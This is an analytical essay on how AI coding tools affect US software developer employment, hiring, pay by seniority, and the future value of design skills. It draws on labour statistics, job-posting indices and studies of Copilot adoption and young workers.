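The wider labour market is weak too, so a fall in developer jobs now would be weaker evidence about AI than the same fall during a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* reports growth of only about half a percent. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

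### Job postings and hires

Data on job postings is available almost immediately, so people quote it more often than employment figures. How good or bad the postings data looks depends mainly on the starting date of the comparison.

Postings for technology jobs peaked in early 2022 at more than double their February 2020 level, according to *The US tech hiring freeze continues* (2025), a study by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* describes the rise and fall in software vacancies as the largest in any field. In June 2026, software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level and little more than a third of their peak. But Indeed Hiring Lab also reports that software postings had risen almost 15 percent since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025, while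 postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase over the latest year.

Most of that recovery came before the spring of 2026. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's copy of the index, sets February 2020 at 100.

| Date | Index of software postings |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | above 200 |
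| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 |
| 27 February 2026 | 71.0 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 |
| June 2026 | about 72.5 |

Measured from FRED's figure for 7 February 2025, job postings had risen only 9 percent by May 2026. Claude Code came out two and a half weeks after that February date, when postings were probably even lower, so the recovery looks larger when measured from its launch. Measured from FRED's figure for late February 2026, postings had risen just 2 percent by June.

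Data from technology companies suggest the same levelling-off. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses a database of openings at more than 9,000 such companies worldwide. Openings for engineers grew by 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and 2.5 percent in the latest year, and there were fewer in November than in March. But openings for technology recruiters have almost quadrupled since mid-2023, which Rachitsky sees as a hopeful sign because companies may be preparing to hire again.

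Actual hires look much worse. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the peak in 2022, and the number has fallen every year since. Rachitsky notes that since January 2024 openings have risen by 44 percent while hires have fallen by 17 percent, and concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. That may be true, but the openings are worldwide and the hires are American, so part of the gap could come from companies hiring in other countries. Companies also sometimes advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

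Employment can grow even while hiring halves, because it depends on how many people leave as well as how many join. Suppose a firm with 100 developers lost 20 in 2022, mostly to better offers, and hired 25. In 2026 nobody is making better offers, so only 7 leave and the firm hires 9. Hiring has fallen by nearly two thirds, but the firm has grown in both years. This is probably the main reason Bessen's report of record employment and job seekers' accounts of a terrible market are both accurate.

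### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a jobs research organisation, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap to companies not hiring people, not to layoffs.

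The estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with 33.4 million on the old trend, a gap of about 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 are jobs that the trend would have added since then. The 800,000 figure depends on the choice of base years. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable, and it is striking because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs in the same period.

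We can infer little about developers from this finding, because they hold roughly one in twenty of these jobs. White-collar employment can shrink while the number of developers grows, as apparently happened in 2025. But the report describes a kind of job loss that would be easy to miss among developers too. A company that stops replacing people who leave makes no announcement, and nobody appears in the layoff figures. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

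### Other explanations for the slowdown

The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 makes later figures hard to interpret. A company that hired four years' worth of developers in two years needs few new ones for the next two, with or without AI. Any comparison with the 2022 peak therefore mixes the effects of AI with the end of the boom. Interest rates rose at the same time. When borrowing was nearly free, investors funded young companies that spent most of their money on developers. Indeed Hiring Lab dates the plunge in job postings to the months when the Federal Reserve began raising rates.

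Crane and Soto tried to separate such causes from AI. If higher rates had hurt technology companies in general, employment of their accountants and salespeople should have slowed too. They built a measure of these industry-wide shocks, checked it against historical cases, and found that the shocks didn't explain the slowdown. Something seems to have affected coders in particular around the time ChatGPT appeared.

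AI is one possible explanation, but the timing is a little early. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT came out, and the AI tools of 2022 mostly offered only autocomplete. Companies may also have over-hired developers more than they did accountants, and an industry-wide measure would not show that difference.

A tax change had a similarly narrow effect. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for software development costs over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad, instead of taking it all in the year they paid. Suppose a young company took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers. It could deduct only a tenth of that in the first year, so it owed 21 percent tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, with no money left to pay it. If it had spent the money on salespeople instead, it would have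 owed no tax.

Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic software development in July 2025, so tax changes make the recovery in job postings as hard to explain as the slump. Postings rose after Claude Code appeared, but much of the rise also came after the tax change. Anyone who credits AI agents with the recovery has to explain why the lower after-tax cost of developers would not have produced it anyway.

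Changes in job titles can also distort the figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers", who mainly write code, separately from developers, who also design it. Bessen notes that the programmer title has been declining for decades. If a company renames ten programmers as developers, the official number of developers rises by ten without anyone being hired. As titles such as "AI engineer" spread, the number could also fall without anyone losing a job, if survey staff put these people in another category. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns more generally that standard statistics may not fully capture work that new technologies create. Renaming affects Crane and Soto's wider group less, since most renamed coders stay inside it.

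Some of the work may have moved abroad. If so, technology hiring should be strong in India, which does much of its software work for American companies. Indian postings overall were 84 percent above their pre-pandemic level in July 2026, but technology hiring had weakened, and postings for IT infrastructure and support roles had fallen by 24 percent, according to IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026). Software's share of all postings has risen in most of the large economies that Indeed follows, though not in Germany or France. These figures make a simple transfer of jobs to India an unlikely explanation for 2026, but they don't rule one out for 2022 to 2024.

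Finally, the statistics leave out people who make software but aren't developers. The healthcare operator who built her own scheduling and payroll platform would count as a healthcare worker, and since she sold nothing, her software would add almost nothing to measured national output. If many people do the same, software is growing faster than Bessen's 9.3 percent, and developers are responsible for a smaller share of that growth.

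### Schmidt's case for more software and fewer developers

Schmidt, who coaches technology managers, bases his forecast on this last group. He compares software development departments to steam engines. Each engine needed people to tend it, so cheaper steam power led to more engines, more coal and more operators. A development department likewise needed developers, and its output depended on ideas about what to build. Schmidt argues that AI lets people with ideas build software without the department, so more software no longer means more developers. As examples, he cites a newsletter tool, a program for managing his coaching clients and several utilities that nobody else uses, all of which he built himself.

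His claim that companies lack ideas rather than developers has some support in Rachitsky's figures. If ideas are scarce, companies should compete for product managers, who decide what a product should do. Openings for product managers have grown by 56 percent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 percent for engineers, and their share of hires in the five main product roles has risen from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. But actual hiring of product managers has been flat or falling too. A company with plenty of good ideas would also need more product managers once its engineers worked faster, because somebody has to turn each idea into a specification. Deciding what to build has therefore become relatively more important, but this would happen in either scenario.

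Schmidt's second claim, that efficiency is growing faster than the demand for developers' work, was wrong up to 2025. Output grew by 9.3 percent a year and productivity by 6.0 percent, and the official count of developers rose. Average productivity would have grown far faster if most developers were like the freelancer Schmidt mentions, who handles six projects at once. The claim may have become true since then, as coding agents improved greatly in 2026 and Bessen's productivity data end in 2025. Developers would begin to lose jobs if productivity growth passed 9.3 percent a year while output growth stayed the same. The weak job openings and hiring of 2026 are consistent with that, but also with a weak economy.

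The claim about owners who build for themselves is the hardest to test, because neither their work nor their software appears in the figures. It also proves less than Schmidt wants. If a restaurant owner who never employed a developer builds a program she would otherwise have done without, the number of employed developers stays the same. Developers lose work only if she stops paying for something they made. Schmidt says these new builders used to rent standard software, so the loss would fall first on the companies that sell it. Software publishers employ only about 10 percent of American developers (some 170,000 people), so even a severe decline there would leave most developers' jobs untouched.

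Do-it-yourself software is therefore a good reason to expect rapid growth in the number of programs without similar growth in developer jobs. The number of developers would fall substantially only if Schmidt's second claim came true, and it had not as of the latest annual count.

### What each scenario predicts by the end of 2028

The Bureau of Labor Statistics will probably publish its count for 2026 around August 2027 and its count for 2027 a year later. The other series come out more often. The cut-offs below are judgements, set far enough from recent values that ordinary ups and downs are unlikely to cross them.

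| Series | Latest value | Rising-demand scenario | Falling-demand scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official number of developers | 1.72 million in 2025 | Above 1.8 million in the 2027 count | Below 1.65 million in the 2027 count |
| Output growth minus productivity growth | About +3 points a year | Stays positive even if productivity grows by more than 10% a year | Turns negative |
| Indeed's index of software postings | About 72 | Above 90 | Below 60 |
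| Software engineers hired in a year | 113,000 | Above 150,000 | Below 90,000 |
| Openings for engineers and product managers | Product managers growing faster | Both grow | Engineers shrink, while product managers may still grow |
| Developers as a share of all workers | Slightly up in 2025 | Rises | Falls, even in a healthy economy |

A count of about 1.77 million for 2027 would simply continue last year's growth and would favour neither scenario.

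The table omits total software output because it could rise in both scenarios. Output would fall only if AI did so many tasks directly that people stopped wanting programs, so a sustained fall would be strong evidence for that version of the falling-demand scenario.

In the falling-demand scenario, job postings and hires should drop first. Employment would then fall slowly as companies left vacancies unfilled, with large layoffs last if they came at all. A recession would look much the same at the start. To tell the two apart, analysts can compare developers with other staff at the same companies, as Crane and Soto do. If accountants and salespeople keep their jobs while developers leave and nobody replaces them, a weak economy is a poor explanation.

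A rise in the number of developers would be harder to interpret than a fall, because in the worked example the amount of human work did not fall until AI had taken over most of the architecture. Record employment in 2028 would be reassuring only if agents were still bad at extending their own programs.

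## Working out what software skill is worth in each scenario

The number of developers could rise while many of them see their skills lose their value, because the job combines writing code, designing systems, checking results and knowing something about what users need. Each of these skills keeps its value only if people still have to do the work and few people can do it.

### Which tasks a machine takes

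In *Expertise* (2025), MIT researchers Autor and Thompson explain how automation can raise the price of skill in one job and lower it in another. They compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Pay is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks in work | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks' pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks in work | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
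| Stock and inventory clerks' pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks lost mostly the simpler part of their job, such as basic bookkeeping. They still had to solve the harder problems, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks lost the hardest part, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do the job, and pay fell.

The theory assumes that people who can do a difficult task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse. It also assumes that whoever holds a job must do every task in it that machines can't, so removing a task changes who qualifies. Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations, measuring the expertise each task required by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent.

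They concede that accounting clerks may instead have lost jobs because faster clerks soon did all the accounting anyone wanted. They rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1, which optimists about software also need to assume.

### If AI takes only the coding

Coding is a simple task for some developers and the most expert task for others. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers' pay to rise as AI takes over routine code and leaves them more time for architecture. Writing working code was the main skill junior engineers had to offer, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall, while the field may attract more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill.

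How far designers' pay rises depends on how many developers can design. In the worked example, a workforce of 100 did 80 units of coding and 20 of architecture. If AI does the coding and the elasticity is 1.5, architecture work rises to 160 units, more than the workforce could do even if everyone could design. Designers could then demand much higher pay, at least until this made programs more expensive. With an elasticity of 0.5, architecture work rises only to 40 units, while idle coders look for other work. If more than 40 percent of developers can design, there isn't enough design work for all of them, and their pay could fall even though AI does none of it.

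Checking software becomes more important when agents produce more code than people can review, but that doesn't protect the jobs of everyone who does it. Routine testing is largely coding, and the number of testers is already falling. The more valuable skill is knowing what to test, such as whether anyone can restore a clinic's records from the backup. Knowing this takes much the same experience as design.

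Knowing what users need is worth most to a developer who can also design software. It adds little by itself, because the clinic's owner already knows what the clinic needs. But a developer who has worked for several clinics will ask about a second branch before choosing how to store the appointments.

### If AI takes the architecture too

AI would now have taken the expert tasks from senior developers as well. People would still say what a program is for and accept the result, but far more people can do this than can do the expert tasks. Autor and Thompson's theory then implies lower pay and more people entering the field. Thompson's example, reported by MIT Sloan, is taxi driving. Drivers used to need detailed knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, so pay fell and there were many more drivers.

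The comparison with satellite navigation makes developers' prospects look too good, because people still do the driving. A self-driving taxi is a closer comparison, since the passenger gives the destination and no driver earns anything.

Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which human labour loses all its scarcity value. They point out that teams of people and computers briefly beat computers playing alone at chess, until the computers improved enough to make human help unnecessary. But they think people tend to underestimate how much new work technology creates. About 60 percent of Americans in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. The new work usually goes to different people, however, so it may do little for a developer whose design skill has lost its market value.

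| Skill | Rising-demand scenario | Falling-demand scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Loses most of its price | Loses most of its price |
| Designing systems | Gains, unless too many developers can do it | Loses most of its price |
| Checking results | Gains where faults are hard to see | Keeps some value where a person must answer for failures |
| Knowing what users need | Gains when the same person can design | Stays useful, but people outside software have it too |

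### What Copilot did to hiring at 5,414 firms

Raymond and Dillon provide the best evidence on the case where AI takes over only coding. They studied GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code and answers questions about a program, at 5,414 multinational firms. The firms employ 45 million people, including 38 percent of America's programmers.

Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would be misleading, because the buyers had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed sharply in 2022, before the business version of Copilot existed. Depending on the measure, a simple comparison shows the buyers' technical hiring falling by 10 percent or their technical workforce growing by 7 percent.

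Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem with a natural experiment, a situation in which something close to chance decides who gets a treatment first. All the firms stored their code on GitHub under contracts with scheduled reviews. At a review, a firm's lawyers, security staff and buyers are already looking at GitHub's products, so it is easier to approve a new one. The contracts set the review dates before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023, so the dates did not depend on a firm's plans for AI. Firms with early reviews were larger on average, but controlling for size hardly changed the results.

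A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for review, and it was hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. Only about a fifth of the reviewed firms had Copilot because of the review, so if the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they made 29 percent fewer technical hires per quarter.

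The 29 percent figure is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The 7.6 percent drop is barely statistically significant, so the evidence that hiring fell is better than the evidence on how far it fell.

Departures didn't measurably increase, and the total number of technical workers didn't measurably change. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6 percent fewer means about 16 fewer people a year, or 2 percent of the technical staff, too small a change for the study to detect. Firms also had 14 percent fewer technical vacancies but took no longer to fill them, which suggests they wanted fewer people.

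Two checks make other explanations less likely. A general hiring freeze should also have reduced hiring of accountants, but that didn't fall after the reviews. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, so the annual budget round probably wasn't responsible.

Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired about 40 percent fewer junior software engineers, with no detectable change for experienced ones. To see why, Raymond and Dillon used job descriptions to estimate how much of each role was coding. The share ranged from 47 percent in software engineering to 5 percent in design engineering, which is mostly hardware work. Hiring fell only for juniors in code-heavy roles, not for experienced people in those roles or for juniors in roles with little code.

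Their explanation is that a firm can describe a junior's coding tasks and hand them to AI one at a time, while an experienced engineer's coding is mixed with architecture and responsibility for other teams' work. This also exposes a gap in Autor and Thompson's prediction for juniors. In their theory, less expert people move into a job after machines take its hardest tasks, but this can happen only if enough of the job is left. If a junior mainly wrote code, the firm may not fill the post.

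Experienced recruits became more qualified. After a review, newly hired experienced software engineers had about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. These figures compare all reviewed firms with firms still waiting for one, so the change at firms that adopted Copilot could be larger. External hiring for these posts fell by about 13 percent, while internal appointments held steady, perhaps because knowing the firm's own systems had become more valuable. These results fit the idea that removing simple tasks narrows entry. The study has no pay data, so we can't tell from it whether pay rose too.

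Under most of Raymond and Dillon's assumptions, Copilot wasn't the main cause of the hiring slump. Average technical hiring at these firms fell from 55 people a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. Copilot accounts for 10 percent of that fall if Raymond and Dillon count only the average effect of a review, and 51 percent if they assume every firm that bought Copilot reacted as strongly as those that bought it because of a review.

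The data end in June 2025, before most firms used coding agents. An agent that completes whole tasks could replace more of what experienced engineers do, so their steady hiring while firms used Copilot is weak evidence about 2026. The results also cover only large firms, and a graduate whom one of them turned away may have found work at a smaller company. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

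### Young developers up to 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records that cover another year, for several million employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It again came from less hiring, not more departures, and experienced workers show no similar gap.

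That figure covers many occupations, including customer service. For developers alone, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in October 2026, shows large declines among those aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a fall of nearly 20 percent since 2024 for the youngest group. Its source is a CNBC report on another Stanford publication, so the starting year may have been misreported.

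Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI is the cause. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and something else, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. But this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is particularly good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach.

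Young workers in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed by the middle of 2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom, so about 17 remain to be explained. The Stanford lab thinks causes other than AI probably account for the declines before 2024.

Another reason for doubt is that the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources are much closer on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Most of the disagreement comes from schools and hospitals, where developers are less likely to work than in those services.

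The payroll evidence would be rather weak by itself. But Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern by comparing review dates instead of occupations, so most of these objections don't apply to their study. AI has therefore probably reduced demand for junior coding, though nobody has measured well by how much.

### Pay by seniority

According to Indeed Hiring Lab, only 4.5 percent of software development postings in early 2026 were for entry-level jobs, while 69.3 percent were for senior roles, which typically require at least five years' experience. But entry-level jobs were already scarce before AI. Between 2019 and 2025, their share of technology postings fell by only about one percentage point. The share for mid-level jobs, from which people move up to senior ones, fell by 7.7 points, and the senior share rose by 9.

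*AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) reports Indeed's figures on advertised pay, which cover all the occupations most exposed to AI, not just software jobs.

| Most exposed occupations | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level share of postings | 29% | 10% |
| Senior share of postings | 22% | 47% |

Average advertised pay in these occupations rose by about 46 percent, compared with 25 percent in the least exposed ones. The shift towards senior jobs would have raised the average even if pay at each level had stayed the same. For example, if entry-level jobs paid $80,000, mid-level jobs $120,000 and senior jobs $180,000 in both years, moving from the 2021 shares to the 2026 shares would raise average pay from about $122,000 to $144,000, or 19 percent.

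Comparing senior jobs with each other avoids most of this problem. Their advertised pay rose by 45 percent in exposed occupations and 28 percent in less exposed ones, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts if AI has taken mainly the simpler tasks. But the extra pay that Indeed links to AI exposure since ChatGPT is only about 5.7 percent, or 2.4 percent after allowing for seniority.

Advertised pay is also a poor guide to what people who stay in their jobs earn. People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth* describes an Indeed survey in which most employers said they pay more for recruits with AI skills. More than half of employees in AI-exposed roles said their earnings had stagnated or fallen over the past year. With hiring so low, few developers can get the higher offers.

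The theory does worse on juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older ones after ChatGPT appeared, although the difference later narrowed. Employers may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average for those who remained. They may also find it easier to hire fewer people than to cut starting salaries. Either way, junior jobs have become scarcer without becoming cheaper, the opposite of what happened to inventory clerks. (Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, so the comparison may miss gains among senior developers.)

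Entry may be widening where these figures can't show it, among people such as restaurant owners who build their own programs.

### Who will learn to design

Most senior developers learned to design software by writing code for years and dealing with the results. If firms stop paying beginners to write code, they may later run short of developers who can design software. Duprey quotes Indeed's chief executive on a "vicious cycle" in which employers won't train the juniors who could become the seniors they want.

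No single firm has much reason to break the cycle. Suppose a junior costs $120,000 a year, including a colleague's time, and writes code that would otherwise cost the firm $100,000. Training a future designer then costs a net $20,000 a year. If AI can write the same code for $10,000, that net cost rises to $110,000. A rival can still hire the developer away afterward.

A cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of developers who can design systems. Suppose there are 1,000 of these designers and 40 retire each year. If learning takes five years and half of all recruits give up, firms must hire 80 juniors a year to replace the retirees. A 40 percent cut leaves 48 recruits, of whom 24 will become designers. The number of designers holds steady for the first five years, because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. After that, it falls by 16 a year, and a firm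 that starts hiring juniors again has to wait five years for new designers.

The loss of designers would matter most in the rising-demand scenario, where the need for design could grow several times over, but in the falling-demand scenario those designers would not be needed. Whether a firm trains designers therefore depends on its forecast, and if most firms wrongly expect AI to take over design soon, they will create a shortage.

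Autor and Thompson expect other ways of learning to appear if expertise stays valuable enough. Residencies like those for doctors, simulators like those for pilots, and trade apprenticeships could work for software, but beginners would probably bear more of the cost than when firms paid them to learn. Raymond and Dillon's results suggest another route. Among junior technical recruits at firms that adopted Copilot, the share entering code-heavy roles fell from 72 to 52 percent. More of them now start in fields such as infrastructure and security, where they may learn a good deal about how designs fail by keeping systems running.

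AI could also make learning faster. Autor and Thompson cite research in which AI tools helped junior customer service workers mainly by letting them master the job sooner. A similar effect is plausible in software design, where feedback has always been slow. The clinic's owner took two years to discover that the booking program lacked a customer identifier. Few developers have ever had the chance to compare two designs for the same program, but a student could ask an agent to build the program with and without the identifier, then ask it to make both versions support twenty clinics the same afternoon and see which handles the change better.

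But customer service is very different from software design, and an agent that repairs every bad design by itself might teach a student very little. Raymond and Dillon add that novices gain the most from AI in experiments on individual tasks, yet firms have been hiring fewer of them. Faster learning helps beginners only if they have somewhere to learn and a reason to expect a job afterwards.

### Beck's advice and where it fails

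For both scenarios, Beck advises developers to use AI for the obvious work and build up their understanding, integration and judgement. He uses "integration" to mean making many cheap pieces of software work together, and "judgement" to mean knowing what is worth building. These skills will set the remaining programmers apart if machines replace routine coding, and will distinguish the good programmers from the rest if cheap tools create many new ones.

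The evidence up to mid-2025 supports him. Firms that adopted Copilot kept hiring experienced engineers, whose jobs combine coding with design and judgement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found faster employment growth among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't easily write down.

But Beck's two futures, with fewer programmers or more, differ from the falling-demand and rising-demand scenarios. The number of programmers can fall while people still do all the architecture, as happens in the worked example when AI only codes and the elasticity is 0.5. Beck's advice works well in that case, since the only paid work left is the kind he recommends learning. If AI designs everything, it also takes over integration. Understanding a system then mainly helps the people accountable for its failures. Judgement about what to build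 remains useful, but the clinic's owner may have more of it than any developer.

Autor and Thompson give a reason not to count on tacit knowledge for long. Older computer programs could follow only rules that somebody had written down, which protected skills that people couldn't put into words. AI can learn such skills from examples.

Beck's advice also assumes that a skill that wins jobs will pay well. If 100 developers compete for 20 jobs, good judgement may decide who gets them, but the other 80 will still be willing to do the work for less.

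Whether design is worth learning depends on how long design work will need people. Suppose an experienced developer gives up $30,000 of income to become a better designer, then earns an extra $20,000 a year until AI takes over design. If the chance of AI taking over is p each year, and we ignore retirement, the developer can expect (1 − p)/p years of extra pay.

| Chance each year that AI takes over design | Expected extra pay | Chance that design still needs people after five years |
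|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180,000 | 59% |
| 30% | $47,000 | 17% |
| 50% | $20,000 | 3% |

The training is worthwhile if the yearly chance is below 40 percent. The AI Futures Project forecasts a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to that limit or above it. A beginner who needs five years to learn design faces much worse odds, so Beck's advice suits experienced developers better than students.

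Knowledge of a particular trade is a better hedge against AI that designs everything. A developer who already builds systems for clinics could learn their billing rules fairly quickly, and those rules would still matter if AI designed the software. But the developer would then compete with clinic managers and probably earn what they do.
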